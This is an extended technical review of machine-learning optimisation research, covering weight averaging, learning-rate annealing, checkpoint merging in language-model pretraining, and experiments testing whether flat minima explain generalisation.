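In the AlgoPerf competition, schedule-free AdamW achieved a speed-up of 26.60%, just behind Distributed Shampoo's 27.87% and far ahead of the LAWA entry. It also won the part of the competition that allowed no tuning, with a speed-up of 7.76%. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) shows that it reached the target on seven of the eight workloads in that part, using between 5% and 32% of the permitted time. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) presents the October 2026 results, in which an updated version again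 came first among 13 entries without tuning. An entry whose settings made it effectively equivalent to AdamW, a standard optimiser, came second.

These speed-ups occur in the training run itself, unlike those from averaging saved checkpoints. They come from the whole algorithm, including its settings, so the rankings don't isolate the contribution of averaging. *Through the River* (2025) uses the river-valley picture to explain why schedule-free training succeeds on language models. In this picture, the method stays close to the river without annealing. The analysis relies on simplifying assumptions, and the experiments used small models. The explanation also concerns how well training follows the valley floor, not whether it finds a flatter valley.

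Au and Block (2026), in *Training for the Model You Return*, use the average more directly. Their method, PACE, takes an AdamW step and then pulls the weights part of the way back towards their EMA. With an ordinary gradient step in place of AdamW's, the rule is

w ← w − ηg + C(w̄ − w),

where C, between 0 and 1 for each weight, sets the strength of the pull. They derived the rule by asking how to steer a noisy run on a quadratic loss so that its average lands as close as possible to the minimum. The curvature is fixed in that model, so any improvement there comes from better control of noise and progress.

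The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The figures below are the average loss per token on unseen text, over three runs. Annealing lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of the training steps.

| Method | Learning rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Annealed | 3.531 |
| PACE | Constant | 3.537 |
| PACE | Annealed | 3.507 |

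PACE at a constant learning rate closely matched annealed AdamW throughout the run. AdamW runs annealed to finish at 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget ended at 3.721, 3.597 and 3.530, while PACE was at about 3.707, 3.595 and 3.534 at the same points. So far, PACE does little more than make the annealed model available throughout the run.

Combining PACE with annealing is more interesting, because it reached a loss 0.024 lower than annealed AdamW did. That gain is equivalent to about 9% of the training, at the rate AdamW's annealed loss fell over the last quarter of the budget. In fine-tuning a model with 135 million weights, PACE reached a loss of 1.153 at a constant learning rate, while the best annealed AdamW branch ended at 1.205. Au and Block suggest that the pull speeds up progress along the river. They tested the losses this predicts but not the shape of the valley, and their pretraining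 runs were small by current standards. PACE also must store an extra copy of the weights.

### Averaging in place of annealing in language models

Annealing is awkward in language-model pretraining because one must choose the stopping point before the learning rate starts to fall. Sanyal and colleagues applied LAWA to this problem in 2023 and found that it helped more at high learning rates. According to Ajroldi and colleagues, the averaged models were far ahead early in training but the gap narrowed towards the end. In 2024 Hägele and colleagues averaged over a window of fixed length. Meterez, Nair and colleagues report in *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) that this improved the model throughout training but didn't quite match annealing.

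The largest test comes from ByteDance. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) covers ordinary models with 411 million to 70 billion weights. It also covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The largest of these uses 20 billion of its 200 billion weights at a time. "Merging" here means averaging checkpoints from one run, usually ten of them, counted equally.

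Merging checkpoints from the constant-rate phase raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion total weights and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. These large gains are relative to checkpoints whose learning rate had not been annealed. A fairer experiment split the training of the 13-billion-weight model into two branches after 1.4 trillion tokens and continued each for another 250 billion, one with a constant learning rate and the other with annealing. The merged constant-rate model was well ahead of the annealed branch at first and about level with it later.

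The early lead is unsurprising, since the annealed branch had not yet finished annealing. The later tie matters more because it suggests that a developer can estimate how good the annealed model would be without doing the annealing. The evidence is benchmark scores, which may not reflect small differences in loss.

The best spacing between checkpoints grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights to 80 billion tokens for one with 100 billion weights. Ten checkpoints at the wider spacing span 720 billion tokens. When the 13-billion-weight model had trained on only 204 billion tokens, merging checkpoints spaced 16 billion or more tokens apart gave a worse model than the latest checkpoint, because the merge included weights from the unstable start of training.

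ByteDance's explanation assumes a quadratic loss around a minimum, and ByteDance does not measure flatness. It attributes the success of merging to "complementary" checkpoints, whose errors point in partly opposite directions. But on any bowl-shaped loss, the merged model's loss is no higher than the checkpoints' average loss, and how far their errors oppose each other affects only the size of the gain. The merged model can still be worse than the latest checkpoint, which is the comparison that matters during training.

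Meterez and colleagues ran a harder test of whether one run with averaging can match a separately tuned cosine run at every stopping point. They trained models with 150 million and 300 million weights and measured training length in units of about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently. One unit was 3.3 billion tokens for the smaller model and 6.6 billion for the larger. The smaller model trained for up to 32 units and the larger for up to 16, which is about 106 billion tokens for each.

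One of their methods kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up. The other lowered it roughly in proportion to 1/√t at step t, which doesn't require knowing when training will end. Both used an EMA whose half-life was always 4% of the steps taken so far, so the averaging window grew during training. According to the theory, the best window grows as progress along the valley floor slows, which may be why the results were better than with a fixed window.

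They chose the settings after four units of training and then kept them fixed. With a constant learning rate, the smaller model's loss was never more than 0.0051 above that of the tuned cosine runs, and with the falling rate it was never more than 0.0041 above. For the larger model, both methods beat the cosine runs at every later stopping point. Averaging can therefore replace cosine annealing in these models with almost no loss of quality, although Ajroldi and colleagues found that it could not on most AlgoPerf workloads. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks, optimisers and averaging windows differ.

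How much computation averaging saves depends on the alternative. Training six cosine runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units takes 63 units, while a single averaged run takes 32 and provides a model at all six points, a saving of about half. A fairer comparison is with the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps the learning rate constant and anneals it only at the end. One can branch off at 90% of each length and anneal over the remaining 10%, for a total of about 35 units. The losses from this schedule were also comparable, so averaging saves only about 9% of the computation compared with it.

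Meterez and colleagues also increased the batch size to 4,096 sequences, which makes the gradients much less noisy. A constant rate with averaging then generally beat cosine annealing at every length beyond one unit. In their theory, annealing reduces noise but also slows progress, and the slowdown outweighs the benefit when there is little noise to remove. The theory is for linear regression, where curvature doesn't change, and the experiments are compared with it by loss. Neither supports the idea that averaging works by finding flatter minima.

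### Averaging and annealing together

The methods above try to match annealing. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, instead ask how much annealing to use if one intends to average anyway. Terminal shrinkage averaging (TSA) returns a mixture of the last weights and the mean of recent checkpoints,

(1 − α)w + αw̄.

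An α of zero gives the last weights and an α of one gives LAWA. On a quadratic loss, a larger α removes more noise but puts more weight on outdated checkpoints, so the best value can lie between zero and one.

They tested this on a model with 286 million weights, training it five times with the data in different orders. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text. With the usual schedule, α = 0.4 improved it by 0.0008, while LAWA made it worse by 0.0007. Each run was very short, at about 98 million tokens, or one token for every three weights. The averaging window covered 7.5% of the run, much more than the 1% that worked best on AlgoPerf. The model was probably still improving quickly, in which case including old checkpoints makes the average worse, so LAWA's failure here may not carry over to longer runs.

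Next they stopped the annealing early by raising the learning-rate floor from the usual 5% of its peak to 10% and 15%. The table gives the change from the 5% floor in thousandths of a bit per byte, with α = 0.55 for TSA. Lower is better.

| Floor | Last weights | TSA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 15% | +3.8 | −0.8 |

Less annealing harmed the last weights but helped the average. This difference appeared in every run, and also when AdamW replaced the original optimiser. A comparison that uses the same schedule with and without averaging can therefore understate the benefit of averaging, because the best schedule for the last weights isn't the best one for the average.

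A simple case shows why averaging favors a higher learning rate. If α is one and the average contains only the weights before and after a single step, averaging halves the step, so the best step is twice as long as without averaging. The returned weights are the same when each method uses its best step, so this case gives no reason to average. The advantage has to come from longer windows, in which noise from different steps can cancel.

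In a larger model, TSA with the 15% floor lowered bits per byte by 0.09% over three runs, from 0.7202 to 0.7196. One of the three runs also passed the threshold for a public contest to match GPT-2 in the shortest time. The small differences in training time mostly reflected the hardware, so Ousherovitch and Wang don't treat them as evidence of a faster algorithm. Their analysis again relies on an assumed curvature.

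### Averaging across parallel runs

Averaging checkpoints from one run has diminishing returns because it can't remove errors that all the checkpoints share. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to remove more of these errors by averaging across several runs that branch from the same pretrained model. The branches differ in data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimiser. The method averages the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss in each branch, then averages the results across branches.

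They applied this to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains on selected data. Their main model had 7.9 billion weights, 1.3 billion of which were active for each token, and a full branch lasted 600 billion tokens. The scores are averages over many tests.

| Method | After mid-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Best average within one run | 68.55 | 61.11 |
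| Across shorter branches, same total tokens | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Across full-length branches, more tokens | 68.96 | 61.52 |

The gain is only 0.17 points when the total number of tokens is held fixed. Some of that gain may come from selection, since each row after mid-training is the best of several configurations. Stronger evidence comes from a separate comparison of 12 checkpoints from one run with 12 from a pair of runs, drawn from equally large pools. The pair did better for every number of tokens per run, though it used twice as many tokens in total.

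The full-length branches use several times as much computation as a single run, but they still benefit from extra tokens, whereas a single run had stopped improving and eventually got worse. The branches can run at the same time on separate hardware, but this isn't faster training in the AlgoPerf sense.

Huang, Tian and colleagues also measured the validation loss along straight lines between the averaged models from different branches. The loss was lower partway along than at either end, so the branches had settled on different sides of a shared low region. Averaging two branches also helped more when they had moved in less similar directions. Like the line plots for image classifiers, these results support the idea that averaging finds a more central point. They don't show that the curvature is lower there, and the theory behind the method assumes that the curvature is constant.

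### What annealing does to sharpness

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did measure curvature in a language model, in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They compared a constant learning rate with several annealed schedules in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned every model to follow instructions, searching for the best fine-tuning rate for each. The table compares the constant-rate model with the best annealed one on each measure. Loss was measured before fine-tuning.

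| Model and training | Loss | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, pretraining | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion, pretraining | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 |

In all six comparisons, the constant rate gave a higher loss but a better fine-tuned model. The gains are modest, but they are consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

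Yano and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian throughout the smaller model's pretraining. The trace rose as the learning rate fell, and the annealed models ended with a trace two to three times as high as the constant-rate model's. The final stage of annealing therefore lowered the loss but made the solution sharper, which is a problem for any account that links lower pretraining loss to flatter solutions.

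They attribute the better fine-tuning to flatness, reasoning that a model in a flat region can change its weights without losing what it has learned. The trace and the fine-tuned score had a correlation of −0.709 across the schedules, but with only seven schedules, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. Besides the trace, the schedule also changes other things that could affect how a model responds to fine-tuning. An annealed model has settled closer to the bottom of its valley, and its last updates were much smaller.

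The comparison of constant and annealed learning rates did not test averaged weights. Averaging constant-rate checkpoints lowers the loss much as annealing does, but without needing the small steps during which the trace rose, so the averaged model might have both a low loss and a low trace. However, averaging clearly lowered the curvature of only one of the two networks that Kaddour and colleagues measured.

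The ByteDance experiments partly tested whether merging weights helps fine-tuning. Starting from merged weights occasionally gave a better fine-tuned model than starting from the latest checkpoint, but not consistently. Settling the question would require annealing one copy of a constant-learning-rate run, averaging the checkpoints of another copy, and comparing the two at equal loss, both in their Hessian traces and after the same fine-tuning.

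## Tests of whether flatness explains generalisation

Yano and colleagues found that language models with a lower Hessian trace fine-tuned better, but the learning-rate schedules that lowered the trace also changed the models in other ways. Nearly every test of the flat minima hypothesis has this problem, because researchers can't set a network's flatness directly, as they can its learning rate. They have to change something else about training, then work out whether flatness or some other effect of that change affected performance on new data.

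### Large batches and the first correlations

Modern interest in flatness grew out of a 2016 report by Keskar and colleagues that networks trained with large batches did worse on new data than those trained with small ones, and ended at sharper minima. They suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients lets training escape from sharp basins. But a larger batch also makes gradients less noisy and means fewer steps per epoch. Either change could have worsened performance on new data and produced sharper minima as a side effect.

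In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues made a broader comparison. They trained a large set of small image classifiers with many settings and checked which measures predicted generalisation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reports that sharpness correlated strongly with generalisation in that study. It also cites a 2020 critique, according to which the scoring method could hide the cases in which a measure fails.

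### Rescaling two weights

Laurent Dinh and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection in 2017, that one can make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing what the network does. In the two-weight network, multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 moves the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). Their product is still 1, so the network still returns its input unchanged.

| | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
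|---|---|---|
| Product of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature along w₁ | 2 | 0.02 |
| Curvature along w₂ | 2 | 200 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 4 | 200.02 |

If the factor is α instead of 10, the largest eigenvalue is 2(α² + 1/α²), which has no upper limit. The same rescaling works in many deep networks. Their hidden units often use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change.

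The shifted-surface argument for flatness also fails in this example, because it depends on the displacement being about the same size at both minima, and rescaling changes that size. Suppose the product that fits the test data is 1.1 instead of 1. The test loss is then 0.01 at both minima, because the two networks compute the same function. The nearest point with the right product is about 0.07 away from (1, 1) but only about 0.01 away from (10, 0.1). The sharper minimum has 50 times the curvature and about one-seventh of the displacement, and these differences cancel in ½λ_max‖δ‖².

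Defenders of flatness replied with measures that rescaling can't change. One of these, adaptive sharpness, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. To second order, this multiplies the Hessian entry for weights i and j by |wᵢwⱼ|. In the two-weight network, all four entries then equal 2 at every minimum with positive weights, so the largest eigenvalue is 4 at each of them, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

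Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies a similar correction to one chosen layer. It multiplies blocks of the Hessian by products of that layer's weights and adds up the traces. For the second layer of the two-weight network, relative flatness is w₂² × 2w₁², which equals 2 at every minimum. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper solution.

Both measures still depend on how confident a classifier is. Suppose that the last layer has weights W, receives features h and produces class probabilities p. For one training example, relative flatness is then at most

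‖W‖²·‖h‖²·(1 − ‖p‖²).

The last factor is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1, and largest when it gives all classes equal probability. If the scores of two classes differ by 2, multiplying the output weights by 5 makes them differ by 10. Every predicted label stays the same, but the expression falls by a factor of about 90, because the last factor shrinks much faster than the squared weights grow. A network can therefore become flatter by this measure just by becoming more confident, without changing its predictions. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the same effect for adaptive sharpness, which keeps falling towards zero after a network has fitted its training data. They counter it by also measuring sharpness with the outputs scaled to a standard size.

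### Correlations with the corrected measures

Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in larger and more modern networks. They used a rank correlation, which is the share of all model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. If the flat minima hypothesis is right, this correlation should be clearly positive.

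| Models | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Many training settings | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on altered images |
| 50 fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
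| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether outputs were normalised |

Sharpness did not predict which of the BERT models would do well on one test of unfamiliar sentences, even though their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

Among the ResNets, sharpness strongly predicted test error within groups trained with the same augmentation, but this relationship did not hold when the groups were combined. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and some had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness.

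The learning rate explains part of this pattern. Higher rates gave flatter solutions in both kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 and in the fine-tuned CLIP models. High rates often help when a ResNet learns from scratch, so flatness and accuracy rise together. In fine-tuning, high rates damage the features CLIP learned in pretraining, and the flatter models do worse on altered images. If flatness itself improved generalisation, it should have helped in both cases.

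Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a model simple enough to show which measure suits which problem. Its coefficients are βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where u and v are the trained weights. With a suitable correction for scale, average sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ| and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. A small sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, and a small maximum is a good sign when most inputs matter a little, so no single measure of flatness could be right for both kinds of problem. In 200 such models trained on a problem of the first kind, the corrected trace, which measures average sharpness, had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, and the two corrected measures could rank the solutions in opposite orders.

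This matters for weight noise because Orvieto and colleagues showed that its penalty in similar models is also a sum of absolute coefficients. The noise should help when few inputs matter, since this penalty favours solutions that use few inputs. When most inputs matter, the noise could flatten the solution just as much but make it generalise worse.

Two studies from 2026 are more favourable to the hypothesis. In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) derive an exact formula for relative flatness in the last convolutional layer of an image network and report a strong positive correlation between flatness and generalisation. The trace in their formula contains the confidence factor 1 − ‖p‖², so the correlation may partly reflect the confidence of the networks' predictions.

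Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, tested whether flatness explains generalisation with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with carefully tuned settings, running each optimiser 64 times. At a fixed learning rate, adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap at 0.45 to 0.69 within each optimiser, so it accounted for between a fifth and a half of the variation in the gap. This is some of the best correlational evidence for flatness, because the compared runs shared an optimiser and a schedule.

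The correlation did not carry over from one optimiser to another. At a fixed learning rate, Adam's solutions were more than twice as sharp as those of Normalized Muon, a variant that also rescales the weights at every step, yet Adam's average gap was smaller, at 4 points compared with 7. The correlation also disappeared when the learning rate decayed, as it normally does in training. That may be partly because the gap varied less between runs. For SGD, its standard deviation fell from 5.1 points to 0.3. But the decayed runs were also more accurate. Accuracy rose from 80% to 92% for SGD and from 90% to 94% for Normalized Muon, whose solutions were then sharper than SGD's.

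### Sharper networks that do better

A correlation across many runs mixes the effects of everything that differs between them. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) reduced these differences by training each network with and without a particular regulariser, a technique meant to improve performance on new data, while keeping the initial weights and data order the same. They repeated this for ten seeds. In the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 below, higher values on both measures mean sharper minima. The Fisher–Rao norm is another measure that does not change under rescaling between layers.

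| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 72.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.9 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.6 |

The most accurate network was more than a hundred times as sharp as the least accurate one. Even SAM doubled the relative-flatness value. Mason-Williams and colleagues explain this by arguing that a network needs more precise weights to learn a more demanding function. To illustrate, they trained small networks to tell apart two rings of points, one inside the other. Moving the rings closer together made the solutions sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly.

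A less interesting explanation is that the sharpness scores reflect the networks' confidence. The two sharpest networks in the table fitted their training images less completely than the others, and a network that is unsure of some images scores as sharp. Another of their experiments also supports this explanation. A network that had memorised entirely random labels scored only 47 on relative flatness, where lower means flatter, far below the accurate networks trained with augmentation. It was wrong about nearly everything it had not memorised but was probably very confident, and the curvature of the loss at the output depends on the predicted probabilities, not on whether the labels are right. However, the same network was by far the sharpest on the Fisher–Rao norm, at 283.

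The matched seeds show that the regulariser caused both the sharpness and the better accuracy, but not that the sharpness caused the accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues say that this causal question remains open. The experiment does refute the rule that the flatter of two networks can be expected to do better.

Fan and colleagues found another exception by changing the amount of training data. They trained some networks on a small part of a dataset and others on more of it, then measured every solution on the loss surface of the small part alone. All the networks fitted those few examples. From each solution, they moved along 500 random directions until the loss crossed a threshold, then used the distances moved to estimate the volume of the basin.

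On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, networks trained on 60 examples reached a test accuracy of about 67%, and those trained on all 60,000 reached about 98%. On the surface defined by the 60 examples, the networks trained on all 60,000 sat in much smaller basins. Volume exaggerates such differences, since shrinking every distance by 1% in a network of 100,000 weights divides the volume by about 10⁴³⁶. But the distances were also shorter for the networks trained on more data.

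Fan and colleagues explain this by how extra data changes the loss surface. Almost every basin shrinks as examples are added, but the basins of poor solutions shrink faster, so the basin of a good solution that was once relatively sharp becomes the largest. Training on 60 examples doesn't find that solution because other basins are still much larger.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that flatter solutions on a given surface always generalise better. It is less relevant to weight noise or averaging, because the better networks were trained on examples that the others weren't, whereas noise and averaging have to find a better solution with the same data. Fan and colleagues found the opposite relationship when the amount of data was fixed, as SAM and small batches both led to larger basins and better test accuracy.

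### Grokking and attempts to control flatness

In grokking, a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data, so researchers can observe the two separately. For example, a network trained on some of the possible sums modulo 97 soon gets all of those right but fails on most of the others. Thousands of training steps later, it starts to get the unseen sums right too. If flatness drives generalisation, flatness should change at that point, and forcing it to change should affect generalisation.

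Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, found that their measure of relative flatness stayed high while a small transformer memorised its sums and dropped sharply around the time it began to generalise. They accepted that this timing proves little, since a third factor could cause both, so they added a term to the loss that rewarded sharpness.

A ResNet-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with this term reached about 60% accuracy on unseen images, compared with about 78% at best. A vision transformer trained with it on 100 ImageNet classes reached about 38%, compared with about 43%. When Han and colleagues removed the term partway through training and applied standard regularisation, accuracy recovered, and the CIFAR-10 network's relative-flatness value had fallen from 2,210 to 1.9 by the end.

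As a control, they also tried a loss term that discouraged neural collapse, the tight clustering of each class's features that often occurs late in training. This term changed the features but not the accuracy, so the damage from the sharpness term was not simply the result of adding a competing goal to the loss.

These results don't justify the word "necessary". The sharp network's 60% accuracy on ten classes is six times what guessing would give, so the network had learned a good deal that carried over to new images. The term also worked against the training objective because, as Han and colleagues explain, it is effective only while the network is uncertain, whereas ordinary training reduces uncertainty. It may have lowered the accuracy by keeping the network uncertain, with sharpness as a by-product. The recovery also coincided with new regularisation, so we can't attribute it entirely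 to removing the term.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, identified a separate flaw in the measure. Han and colleagues used the upper bound ‖W‖²·‖h‖²·(1 − ‖p‖²) because it takes little computation. Adding the same amount to the weights of every class raises all the class scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, one feature equal to 1 and output weights of −1 and 1, the squared length of the weights is 2. Adding 10 to both weights gives 9 and 11, with a squared length of 202. The bound is now 101 times as high, but the network's predictions and exact relative flatness are unchanged.

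This matters for the intervention because a network can raise the bound partly by growing the redundant component of its weights. Opazo also took 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions and shifted one network in each pair so that its bound was 100 times as high. When both networks received the same training step with the sharpness term, their predictions diverged in every pair. They did not diverge when the term used weights with the redundant component removed. In a test on modular addition, Opazo kept the bound about 100 times too high throughout training by changing only the redundant component. Grokking began at exactly the same time as in the unshifted runs for all five seeds.

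The shifts in these tests were deliberately extreme. In normally trained image networks, the redundant component added only about 10% to 12% to the bound at first, and less later. Opazo also reproduced the main effect. A term that rewarded sharpness lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered once the term was gone. But the runs did not consistently memorise first and generalise later, as grokking would require, and the results on modular addition were inconclusive. Opazo leaves open whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

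Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tried to bring on grokking by making networks flatter. The study trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 or 113 with SAM, weight decay, both or neither. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone reached the threshold of 99% accuracy on unseen sums. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, 99% did, with or without SAM. The largest speed-up from adding SAM, compared with weight decay alone, was in one-layer networks adding modulo 97.

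| Training | Runs that generalised | Mean epochs needed | Largest eigenvalue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | 0.16 |
| SAM, radius 1.25 | 0 of 5 | – | 0.00001 |
| SAM, radius 1, with weight decay | 5 of 5 | 2,798 | 0.73 |

The flattest networks by far had only memorised the training data, so flatness, at least as SAM produces it, is not sufficient for generalisation on this task. Han and colleagues had argued that flatness is necessary. The two results can both hold, because a network could need both flatness and something that only weight decay supplied.

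SAM did bring generalisation forward when combined with weight decay, by a factor of up to 4 in epochs. Because SAM doubles the computation per step, it reduced total computation by at most a factor of about 2. For two-layer networks, the best speed-up was about 2 in epochs, so SAM saved no computation. The fastest runs were not consistently flatter than the runs with weight decay alone, since they were much flatter with two layers but sharper with one.

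Harwani offers a small theoretical model of the difference. A network has to output the product of the first two entries in a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. One solution memorises the n training examples, using a separate hidden unit for each. Another generalises, using one unit for each combination of the first two entries. The two have the same Hessian trace. With d = 10, n = 100 and all scales set to 1, the trace is 12 for both, but the squared length of the weights is 9,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the generalising one. Weight decay therefore favours the generalising network, while a penalty on the trace favours neither.

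The model explains less well why SAM speeds up grokking, and the reason is still unclear. Harwani proves that for some weight sizes the memorising solution is stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM, so SAM would leave it sooner. Yet the largest eigenvalue in the same example is 0.12 for the memorising solution and at least 1 for the generalising one, which concentrates the same total curvature in fewer directions. If the memorising solution is too sharp for SAM to stay there, so is the generalising one, unless the weights also change scale.

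Harwani found similar speed-ups with image and text networks, though some of the thresholds were low. A network classifying film reviews as positive or negative counted as generalising at 54% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%.

Even whether a network becomes flatter as it generalises depends on the measure. Han and colleagues found that a network became flatter by their measure as it grokked. But Fan and colleagues found that basin volume shrank steadily as test accuracy rose in a simpler network trained on modular arithmetic. They suggest that the final network implements a simple algorithm but needs precise weights. If so, the description-length argument for flatness fails at its first step, because a network can have a short description even if its weights must be specified precisely.

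### The best case for flatness

Defenders can give up the universal rule and still reasonably hypothesise that, among networks with the same architecture, data and optimiser, the flatter ones tend to generalise better, provided that the measure of flatness is unaffected by changes to the weights that do not alter the predictions.

Several results fit this narrower claim. Čović and colleagues found the predicted correlation within each of their optimisers at a fixed learning rate, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found it among ResNets trained with the same augmentation. Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on some wrongly labelled examples perform badly and sit in smaller basins on the loss surface for the correctly labelled examples. Rewarding sharpness harmed image classifiers in two independent sets of experiments, while discouraging neural collapse did not harm them. Most of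 the counterexamples change the data, the augmentation or the optimiser along with the flatness, so they don't bear on the narrower claim.

Han and colleagues also suggest that SGD may already find solutions that are flat enough. If so, sharper solutions would do worse and flatter ones little better, which would explain both the failure of their sharpened networks and the modest gains from methods that seek flatness.

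The narrower hypothesis has two weaknesses. First, the correlation in Čović and colleagues' runs vanished under the decaying learning rate that produced the best networks. Second, the hypothesis is hard to refute because researchers can attribute any failure to the measure they chose. Adaptive sharpness replaced the Hessian's eigenvalues in this way, and Čović and colleagues suggest that a measure not yet identified might do better still. A convincing test would specify the measure before training starts.

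### What follows for weight noise and averaging

A training method can make a network both flatter and better on new data without the flatness causing the improvement. High learning rates and augmentation both show that a single change to training can easily raise or lower flatness and accuracy together.

Rescaling can test whether flatness explains the gains from weight noise. Suppose training with noise takes the two-weight network from (10, 0.1) to about (1, 1), which cuts the largest eigenvalue from 200 to 4. Multiplying one weight by 10 and dividing the other by 10 makes the network sharp again without changing any prediction. A ReLU network trained with noise could be rescaled in the same way and would keep all of its gain in test accuracy. The gain therefore can't come from a low trace or a low top eigenvalue as such. It must come from a property that rescaling doesn't change, such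 as the sparse coefficients in Orvieto and colleagues' regression models.

Batch normalisation makes this a practical concern. It cancels any change in the overall scale of the preceding layer's weights, so doubling those weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged but cuts the curvature of the loss with respect to them to a quarter. Training with noise of a fixed size therefore favours larger weights, which lower the measured trace without changing the predictions. Scaling the noise to the size of each filter removes this effect. Jacobson and colleagues scaled the noise this way and found no gain in accuracy with exact weights.

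For weight averaging, the bias is in the opposite direction. The mean of several scattered weight vectors is shorter than a typical vector among them, which by itself raises the curvature in layers followed by batch normalisation. The drop in the largest eigenvalue that Kaddour and colleagues measured on their Wide ResNet is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of scale. But averaging also improved their code network, whose largest eigenvalue hardly changed, so at least some of the benefit does not come from lower curvature. It may come from cancelling noise, from a more central position in the basin, or both.

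Crediting flatness with the rest of the improvement would require comparing networks trained with and without noise or averaging that have the same training loss and the same value of a flatness measure unaffected by rescaling the weights. If the networks trained with noise or averaging still did better, flatness could not explain their whole advantage. Orvieto, Li, Izmailov, Kaddour and their colleagues report both flatness and accuracy, but do not make this comparison. If Han and colleagues are right that ordinary SGD already finds flat enough solutions, weight noise and averaging have little to gain by flattening them further, even if the flat minima hypothesis is true.
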